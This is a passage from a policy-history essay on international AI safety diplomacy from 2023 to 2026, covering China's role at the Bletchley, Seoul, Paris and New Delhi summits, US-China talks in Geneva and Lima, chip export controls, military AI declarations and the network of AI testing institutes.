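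The evidence about censorship is strong, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A government that wants control also has reason to fear a model that nobody can control or that helps a terrorist make a pathogen. China is also not alone in viewing AI as a matter of national security. In June, Devlin had quoted Lord Sedwill, a former British national security adviser, who called AI "the future of defence capability" and wanted Britain to invest in AI-driven weapons. Chatham House saw Chinese regulation as a reason to invite China, because China had written detailed rules that would also affect AI in other countries.

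Air Street made a better point about accidents. It cited research on how Chinese authorities conceal bad news, and noted that they covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for four months and suppressed early warnings about Covid-19. A government with that record might well hide an AI accident, but that would make it more important for other countries to have a contact they could ask about rumours of one.

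Truss's most specific security argument was a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2020 Dowden, then the minister responsible, decided to remove its equipment from Britain's 5G networks, and Truss thought the same concerns should have guided the invitation. The comparison does not fit a conference well, because network equipment stays in place for years and carries other people's communications, while a delegate at a plenary session hears speeches. It would fit joint testing of unreleased models much better, since testers may get lasting access to sensitive systems.

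Other critics were more concerned with what the invitation would signal. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engagement "only makes us look weak". HuffPost UK reported that he had earlier told the Daily Mail that China did not belong to the "free world". Hunt answered that dialogue did not require Britain to compromise its values, and that officials would be open about practices they found unacceptable. Chatham House thought China's attendance would raise Britain's prestige, particularly since several G7 leaders would be absent. That is a reason for a British government to want China there, but it is little evidence about whether China's attendance would make anyone safer.

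Air Street also worried that China would use its seat to rewrite the rules. It said that at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body for telecoms standards, China had made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted, and had told some to obstruct study groups until the groups accepted Chinese proposals. If Chinese negotiators had weakened the Bletchley text, critics could have used that as an argument against the invitation. Readers can partly judge this worry from the final text.

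Few of these objections concerned the theft of technology at the summit. Among MPs, Bob Seely, a Conservative who wanted a tougher policy on China, came closest to raising it. He told Forrest and Devlin that China might use the summit to find out what other countries were doing and then go its own way. But he thought the invitation was broadly good news, because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had begun. Chatham House, which also favoured inviting China, described the danger at greater length than most opponents did. It recalled that Britain and its allies had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021. To reconcile this with the invitation, it cited British policy, which left room for cooperation depending on "the choices China makes".

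### The first day and the declaration

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. Raimondo said that nations had to look for global solutions even while they competed vigorously.

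*For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* (Horsfall) reports that Wu called for countries to share knowledge and make AI technologies available "to the public on open source terms". Taken literally, his proposal would have left spies much less to steal, because companies would have published their technology. It would also have suited China, whose developers were behind their American competitors and could have built on their work. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) reports that most of the AI safety specialists at the summit saw serious risks in completely open models, although a few firmly defended them. Cuéllar attended as president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that had advised the British organisers.

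The countries published their joint declaration the same day. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed it, as did the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term frontier AI in its usual sense but also includes some narrower systems that could cause harm. The signatories agree that people might deliberately misuse such models or accidentally lose control of them, and they are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The strongest sentence acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

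The declaration's commitments are much weaker than its description of the risks. The signatories resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks through existing organisations and future summits. They plan to build a shared scientific understanding and to write "respective" policies in their own countries, and they resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. No government commits to testing a model, stopping a project or accepting inspectors. This is coordination rather than collaboration, as Bucknall and colleagues define the terms.

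The passage on disclosure is weaker still. The signatories "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce potentially harmful capabilities, but do not ask for test results, methods or models. They ask only for "context-appropriate" transparency and do not specify who should receive the information. A later passage mentions "increased transparency by private actors", but as part of each country's own policy. A company could therefore satisfy the declaration by publishing a general account of its safety procedures, and neither the Chinese nor the American government could use the text to demand anything from the other country's developers.

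Jones's prediction about military AI was correct. The signatories did not mention military AI, and the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded that it was not the main subject of discussion on either day. The signatories also did not mention espionage, the theft of models or export controls, subjects on which China and the United States could hardly have agreed on wording.

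The declaration offers little evidence for Air Street's fear that China would turn the rules in an authoritarian direction, perhaps because it contains few rules. The signatories twice leave room for countries to differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which an authoritarian government would welcome. But the governments that agreed the testing plan without China the next day also deferred to "locally applicable legal frameworks", so Western countries wanted the same freedom. The declaration also lists human rights, privacy and bias reduction among the matters that governments need to address. China endorsed this wording but took on no duty to apply it.

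In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that people who had opposed inviting China and people who had thought it would never agree to anything were both wrong. China's signature did prove the second group wrong, but it could not disprove Truss's prediction that China would sign such agreements and then ignore them. Still, Sunak seemed to have survived the controversy politically, as Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*.

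### Where Wu went on the second day

On Thursday, 2 November, British officials did not list China among the like-minded participants. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and the British government declined to explain why. The next day, his ministry said that he had been there and had attended a top-level ministerial meeting, The Japan Times reported.

Other accounts support the claim that Wu was present but describe the occasion differently. Hall and Ray, in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), wrote that he attended closed-door "government leaders' meetings" that day and that nobody acknowledged it publicly at the time. This could mean that he sat with Sunak and the American vice president, Kamala Harris, but his own ministry, which had every reason to emphasise his access, claimed only a ministerial meeting. That also fits the plan Forrest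 and Devlin had reported the week before, in which Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, would lead the ministers' meetings while Sunak gathered a smaller group. So Wu most probably met the other ministers and missed Sunak's session.

The one decision that the British government's published record attributes to the ministers that day was to work together on a "State of the Science" report about frontier AI, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead. Sunak said that every country had agreed to nominate experts. China could take part without seeing anyone's secrets, because the report was meant for governments to publish.

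Cuéllar attended the more exclusive leaders' session, a final closed meeting with Sunak, Harris, the president of the European Commission, the Italian prime minister, heads of AI companies and some civil society groups. They discussed what level of capability makes a model dangerous, how to check that countries that agree to cooperate behave reasonably, and how to engage China. Cuéllar names no Chinese official among the participants.

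### Model testing without China

The main result of the second day was a plan to test the next generation of models before and after release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments that backed it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, together with the European Union. The participating companies, none of them Chinese, were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

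Cuéllar instead writes that 28 governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, jointly committed to testing before release. But the official statement lists none of those four. He seems to have combined the first day's declaration with the second day's testing plan. Sunak distinguished the two in his closing speech, saying that every country at the summit had signed the declaration, while "like-minded governments" and companies had made the testing agreement.

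Several features of the plan would have made Chinese membership difficult. The tests were to cover national security risks, and governments would work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They would share results only where this was safe and secure, and only with countries where companies would deploy the model. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so under this rule China would have had no claim to ChatGPT's test results. The governments also meant to develop common testing methods and explore staff exchanges. A visiting tester from another government could learn a great deal about how companies find dangerous abilities in their models.

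The British government launched the AI Safety Institute, which it described as its contribution to the collaboration. The United States announced its own institute. The companies at the summit agreed to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had to their models, so the British institute would soon hold information that a competitor would value.

The division between the two days made sense if the aim was to protect secrets. China contributed to the public text and the scientific report, where it could learn little beyond what would be published, but was not part of the work that required access to unreleased models. The British government never said this was its reason for the division. Allied reluctance, criticism from Conservative MPs and Sunak's wish to announce an agreement may have mattered as much.

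Chinese commentators had objected to such an arrangement in advance. China Daily called it "ludicrous" that a Chinese delegation should wait for like-minded countries to make decisions, and suspected that the summit would let a group led by the United States impose its rules. The testing plan only partly justified that suspicion. The governments intended to write standards without China, and other countries might later feel pressure to adopt them. But each government took responsibility for models developed in its own country, so the immediate burden fell on Western companies, not Chinese ones.

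The same feature limited the plan's value for safety, because the plan gave nobody a way to examine a Chinese model before release. The participants said only that they would look to work with "further countries". The following year, more governments set up testing institutes and linked them in a network, but China was again not a member.

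## Talks in Geneva, Seoul and Lima, 2023 to 2024

Two weeks before Gina Raimondo shared a stage with Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley Park, her US Commerce Department tightened limits on the chips Chinese companies could buy. Over the following year, Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions at all three main meetings where the two governments discussed AI. The governments still held a round of official talks in Geneva, supported each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations, and agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China also attended the second AI safety summit, in Seoul, but did not endorse the ministerial statement.

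### What the chip controls restricted

Companies train frontier AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to the most advanced of these chips, to goods for building supercomputers, and to equipment for making advanced chips. The announcement from its export licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was titled *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said that China used such technology to develop advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The rules also restricted expertise by requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

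Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim three weeks earlier. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but Sullivan (2022) argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He discussed export controls and intellectual property theft under the same heading, treating both as part of the problem of competitors eroding American advantages. A Chinese official who read the speech could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to keep China behind in computing generally, as well as keep chips out of Chinese weapons.

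The 2022 rules did not cover powerful chips whose links to other chips were slow enough, and Nvidia designed versions for China that met this condition. In October 2023 the department stopped considering link speed and added a limit on a chip's computing power per unit of area. It also required a licence for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. This time the department explicitly named AI as a military concern, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new chip rule was to take effect on 16 November, the day after Biden was to meet Xi Jinping. That was thirty days after the announcement, probably an ordinary notice period, but the timing can't have helped the Americans present AI safety as a separate subject.

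### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems. The Chinese statement was vaguer, and the form and content of the talks remained unclear, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Xi also told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests (Xinhua, *Xi says US actions against China hurt China's legitimate interests*, 2023).

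American officials lowered expectations before the first round in Geneva. They told reporters that they did not want a joint statement, that the talks were not meant to promote "any form of technical collaboration", and that American technology protection policies were not open to negotiation, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). A reporter asked whether they would raise Chinese hacking and espionage aimed at stealing advanced AI. One official replied that the White House did not get involved in law enforcement issues but each side would discuss its concerns.

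The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans brought officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

Accounts of the talks differ. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, which the Chinese side soon dashed. The Chinese delegates dismissed concerns about AI escaping human control as academic and almost theoretical, then quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another American effort to hold China back.

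The Chinese Foreign Ministry published an account shortly after the meeting. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino*, the ministry said that both sides had presented their views on AI's risks and their measures to address them, and that both recognised that the technology posed risks. It wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in global AI governance, and said China had expressed "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Its spokeswoman did not specify the kind of misuse, according to PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

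The American and Chinese accounts agree that export controls came up. They neither agree nor clearly conflict about runaway AI. The Chinese ministry wrote only of "risks" in general, and a ministry that wanted the meeting to look constructive would have been unlikely to announce that its delegates had dismissed the Americans' main worry. The four attendees were recalling the meeting two years later, when Anthropic's Mythos model had made the danger seem much less theoretical, and this may have sharpened the contrast in their memory.

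Chinese state media were more positive. Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, reported that experts saw the talks as a way for the two countries to learn from each other's experience of governing AI. Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts on the first Sino* described clashes over misuse and restrictions but called a second round likely. No second round took place while Biden was president. Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted in the essay *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue since the Geneva talks.

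### Whether safety limits are a trap

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative that would limit a capability "as being a trap". This was his interpretation of Beijing's thinking, and the Chinese readout supports it only indirectly, by showing that the delegates raised export controls at a meeting about safety.

The suspicion is more plausible for some limits than for others. If two countries agree to stop improving their AI models today, the country that is behind stays behind. If they agree instead on a maximum capability, the weaker country can keep improving until it reaches the maximum, while the leader has to stop sooner, so such a limit would be a poor way to hold the weaker country back. But a country that cannot buy enough chips may never reach the maximum, so even a limit that treats both countries equally on paper could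 preserve the American lead as long as the chip controls remain. A Chinese negotiator therefore had a good reason to ask about chips before discussing limits.

In Geneva, the Americans wanted to compare views on risk. They proposed no limits on AI and had ruled out even a joint statement. They also refused to discuss relaxing the existing export controls on China. From Beijing's point of view, the Americans were asking to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models while denying Chinese companies the chips to build them.

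China Daily made a broader version of this complaint a week after the talks. It described a US congressional bill to restrict exports of AI systems, including model weights, and to let the Commerce Department stop Americans from working with foreigners on systems that might threaten national security. It presented the chip controls and proposed limits on cloud computing as earlier steps in the same escalation. On this reading, a safety agreement could become another justification for keeping technology from China. The bill did combine safety and security in this way, since a system the department considered too dangerous to share would also give American companies an advantage.

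American officials were also suspicious of China. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that Chinese officials were as uninterested in advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He argued that China was behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen another strategy. The Los Angeles Times described a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and secures concessions on that basis. Its examples were China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration, which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage.

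Remler's evidence was mostly about engineers. He said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and some thought they might never catch up with their American competitors. This suggests Chinese companies wanted to be at the frontier in 2026, but it is weaker evidence of what diplomats believed in 2024. Sullivan thought the Chinese government's scepticism was genuine. He said Chinese officials found loss of control "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how they saw AI spreading through China's economy. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions this danger, six months before Geneva, but a government can endorse a joint declaration that mentions a risk without considering the risk urgent.

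### The nuclear pledge in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They agreed that there must always be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, Dawn reported. The USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, noted that China had never made such a statement before.

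The United States had sought this agreement for some time. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported on the eve of the Geneva talks that Washington was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter at a briefing in Lima told Sullivan that China had refused that autumn to sign a similar text from a separate meeting on military AI in Seoul. Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing's reasoning and said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now.

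The pledge is narrower than many later descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times and Bucknall and colleagues describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the whole system of sensors, communications and procedures that a government uses to direct its nuclear forces. The White House mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A military could let AI analyse radar signals, rank possible targets or recommend a response and still say that a human makes the decision.

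Neither government had to reveal a technical secret to make the Lima pledge, which concerns who gives the order to use nuclear weapons. A president can promise to keep that power without explaining how the missiles receive the order or what software his officers use. American engineers had to explain at least the principle of a permissive action link before Soviet engineers could benefit from it, whereas the Lima pledge involved no transfer of technical methods. Both leaders also had a strong reason to keep the promise whether or not the other did, because neither would want a machine to start a nuclear war without him. The United States had already adopted the same rule as its own policy in 2022.

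For the same reasons, the pledge is very hard to check. The leaders announced no inspections and did not define human control. An official with only a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation, and no other information, has much less control over the decision than one who can question the recommendation. To tell these cases apart, an inspector would need to see warning systems, launch procedures and probably the software itself, which are among each government's most closely guarded secrets. In 1988 the Soviet and American teams could agree to measure the yield of an explosion and hide almost everything else, but no single measurement can establish human control. A government could also change its software the day after the inspectors left.

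Sullivan said he was "not saying someone was imminently going to hand over the control of nuclear weapons" to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area, and he called the pledge a place to start, which seems fair. The pledge set a public standard that other governments can cite. Agreeing on it showed that Chinese and American officials could settle on wording about military AI, a subject that the negotiators at Bletchley Park had left out.

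### Who endorsed the Seoul texts

South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI safety summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. National leaders met online on the first day and ministers in person on the second, according to Yang's *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (2024). Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration. The next day 27 countries and the European Union endorsed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement, as recorded in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

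China did not sign on either day of the AI Seoul Summit. No Chinese government official attended the leaders' session, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*. The foundation also wrote that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial text, but this appears to be a mistake, because China is not on the full list of endorsing countries in the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Independent reported that China took part in the summit talks but did not sign.

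Beijing is not known to have given a reason for not signing. The text's content is a better explanation than fear of spying, since Chinese representatives were already in the ministers' meeting and the text was public. Ministers agreed to work together on thresholds at which a model would pose a "severe risk", such as helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight, and to develop guidelines for testing models, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China had endorsed a description of the risks at Bletchley Park, but thresholds and tests could later become standards for its own companies. China had also just said in Geneva that the United Nations should lead on AI governance. Both of these possible reasons are inferred from what China did elsewhere. The signatories included Saudi Arabia, the United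 Arab Emirates and Rwanda, so the text was not reserved for democracies.

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the start of the summit. The companies promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks, to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They did not have to publish details that would increase the risks or reveal too much sensitive commercial information, but could share these privately with trusted bodies, including their own governments. Zhipu could therefore join without showing its methods to an American company or learning anyone else's.

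### Two resolutions at the United Nations

China was more willing to endorse AI texts at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. An American official told Breaking Defense that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the wording. In July the assembly adopted, also without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. The White House later confirmed that each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution.

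General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, and neither text required anyone to open a laboratory to outsiders or disclose a model. Supporting them therefore required little of either government, and both wanted to be seen helping poorer countries. The Chinese resolution called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which sounds like a criticism of export controls. The United States could still co-sponsor it because the text named no country and did not oblige the United States to sell any chips.

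Before the Geneva talks, American officials described their policy as both "a competition to shape the rules of the road" and a search for rules that all countries could accept. At the United Nations, the United States and China found such rules by avoiding the dangers that had divided them in Geneva. The American resolution excluded military uses of AI, and both countries' resolutions dealt mainly with development and access. Neither set out how to test a frontier AI model or when a company should stop building one.

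### How much spying explains

Concern about losing technology best explains why the two governments did no joint work. American officials ruled out technical collaboration before they met the Chinese delegates and said in the same sentence that their technology protection policies were not negotiable. China-US Focus attributed both the export controls and the resistance to joint projects to the military uses of American technology. This concern extended beyond espionage, since these officials would also have worried about a visiting engineer learning a method openly in a joint project.

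There is little sign that spying caused the disagreements in Geneva. Neither government mentioned espionage in its account of the meeting, and American officials had sidestepped the question beforehand. The White House raised Chinese cyberattacks in Lima, but these targeted civilian infrastructure, which threatens sabotage more than the loss of an AI company's secrets. Delegates may have discussed espionage privately and left it out of their public accounts. But both sides agree that China protested against restrictions on technology, and Xi protested to Biden at Woodside and again in Lima. In Lima he said that "small courtyards with high walls" were not what major powers do, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Biden Xi Talk Chip Export Controls in Final Meeting* (2024). He was answering Sullivan's description of the controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits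 on a narrow set of technologies.

The United States and China could still reach some agreements despite the chip controls. The controls were in force when Xi accepted the nuclear pledge, and Biden defended them at the same meeting. They seem to have mattered most where an agreement might have limited what China could build, and the nuclear pledge did not limit any country's chips or models.

Disputes over Taiwan could stop contact between the two governments altogether. China suspended high-level military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, and the talks resumed only after the Woodside summit. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned after the Geneva talks that the AI dialogue could not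 be fully separated from the rest of the relationship. Still, neither government mentioned Taiwan in its account of the Geneva talks, and the Lima meeting produced the nuclear pledge even though Xi listed Taiwan there among four "red lines". The dispute over Taiwan therefore explains why the relationship is fragile better than it explains what the AI talks covered.

Disagreement about risk explains more of that content. If the four attendees remembered correctly, the Americans wanted to discuss a danger that the Chinese side did not take seriously. The two leaders later agreed on a specific rule for only one danger, which both militaries had understood for decades. The newsletter AI Safety in China nevertheless credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the later agreement, and Sullivan called the pledge "a breaking of the seal". He urged Trump's advisers to continue the dialogue, but they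 did not seem particularly interested.

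## Rival declarations and rival institutions, 2025 to early 2026

China took part in the Seoul summit of May 2024 but did not endorse the ministers' statement. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China endorsed the final text while the United States and Britain refused. All three endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, though it required very little of them. By then the United States, Britain and eight other members belonged to a network of testing institutes that did not include China, and China was creating its own institutions.

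The table shows how the three governments responded to the four summit texts and to a separate series of declarations on military AI.

| Text | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
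| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | Yes |

### Who refused to sign in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. China Daily (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, signed the final statement, as did the European Union and the African Union. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Safety, which had been the main subject at Bletchley Park, was now one of many aims.

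Britain's refusal was the more surprising of the two because it had started this series of summits. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security", The Standard reported. The United States had reportedly objected to the wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI", but Downing Street denied that the American refusal had influenced Britain's, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Britain's stated objection was to the text, and it had signed alongside China at Bletchley Park and would do so again in New Delhi.

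The United States did not immediately explain its refusal. The best guide to its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised leaders to be wary when a dominant company asked for safety rules, since the rules might mainly protect that company. Chinese commentators are similarly suspicious of safety proposals from the United States, whose companies dominate the field.

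Vance then said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that his government would protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse". He told the other delegations that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term", citing subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples. He said countries that accepted such partnerships were "chaining" themselves to "an authoritarian master" that wanted to infiltrate and seize their information infrastructure. He named no country, but Space War called the remark a thinly veiled shot at China.

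Vance's warning resembles Truss's 2023 comparison with Huawei, and it applies no better to a summit statement. He never linked theft to the Paris text, and his complaints about regulation better explain the refusal to sign it. But he was discouraging other governments from far more kinds of dealings with China than joint testing of unreleased models.

China's representative, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, said his country was willing to work with others on security and to share its achievements in AI, according to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. The offer was easy to make at the time because DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January for anyone to download and impressed many people who had assumed Chinese companies were further behind.

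### The New Delhi text

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The list published with the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration shows 87 countries as endorsers, including China, the United States and Britain, plus the European Union and a UN fund for agricultural development. Some governments seem to have joined late. On the day of publication, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations, and Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, later gave a total of 91.

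The three governments are not known to have explained in detail why they signed, but the wording probably made signing easy. The passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that "enable innovation", which is close to what Vance wanted in Paris. The participants also promised to respect national sovereignty and spoke well of open-source applications, both of which suit China. The text does not contain the words "safe" or "safety", or mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

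Britain's two complaints about the Paris statement apply at least as well to the New Delhi text, which contains no clearer plan for global governance and covers security in a single short passage that never mentions national security. Either the British government had lowered its standard over the following year, or the reasons it gave in 2025 were incomplete.

Fortune (2026) reported that many had hoped the summit would help middle powers to shape AI, so that its benefits did not go mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. The declaration gave them a series of voluntary projects. One, the Trusted AI Commons, is a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices "that all can access". China and the United States therefore both recognised a scheme for sharing safety tools with everyone, including each other. Neither had to contribute anything, and a government that worried about espionage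 could limit its contributions to what it was willing to publish.

### Fewer signatures on military AI

Governments discuss military AI at separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. China and the United States both endorsed the "Call to Action" from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. In September 2024 the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit, in Seoul, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the outcome document from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026.

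More than 50 countries endorsed the text from The Hague and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul, according to RSIS (2026). In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later grew to 45 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but this was still fewer than had endorsed either earlier text.

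Several delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about the future of the alliance, had caused part of the decline by making some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). This may explain why some American allies hesitated, but it hardly applies to China, which had already declined the Seoul text when transatlantic relations were better.

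Dawn reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits on military AI but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. He added that Russia and China were moving very fast. Like Truss's objection in 2023, this is a weaker objection to a declaration without legal force, although a government may worry that its own citizens and courts will take the promise more seriously than those of a rival.

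Despite its refusals, China was still willing to discuss military AI. Xi accepted the nuclear pledge in Lima two months after his government declined the Seoul text. The A Coruña document contained 20 principles, including one affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. China evidently found it easier to accept a single sentence between two presidents than a long list covering many kinds of weapon.

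### The testing network

The signatories at Bletchley Park had resolved to support an international network of safety research. The governmental part of that network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, when testing institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Before the meeting, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo told the Associated Press that it would be the "first get-down-to-work meeting" after the two summits, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*.

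The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The members planned to build common testing practices, and perhaps to run joint tests and share the results of their national tests. They qualified their plans in every area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each institute could withhold whatever it considered sensitive, even from other members.

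The public record gives little explanation for China's absence. The members promised to engage with countries "in all regions of the world" and did not mention China or any conditions for joining. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence" but gave no reason. The explanation may be partly procedural, because the founders built on a statement of intent from the leaders' session in Seoul, in which no Chinese official took part, and China had no national institute until February 2025.

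That explanation no longer held once China had a counterpart, yet the network still had the same ten members in July 2026. India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, was not a member either, so having an institute evidently does not guarantee membership. Fear of losing technology is a plausible further reason. American officials had ruled out technical collaboration with China before the Geneva talks, which took place six months before the launch. The members did not give this reason themselves, and it is inferred from American policy elsewhere.

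In December 2025 the members changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the network's evolving priorities and that Britain would become its coordinator. The word "safety" had already disappeared from the names of the two founding institutes. Britain's had become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

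The network's published work is mostly about method. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one joint exercise that tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists every member except the United States as a participant. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST announced for the American government in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

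NAAIMES's first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that it is for independent testers. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, keep logs and draw out a model's best performance. Techniques for drawing out that performance can also strengthen a model, but the members seem to have thought general advice on them was safe to publish.

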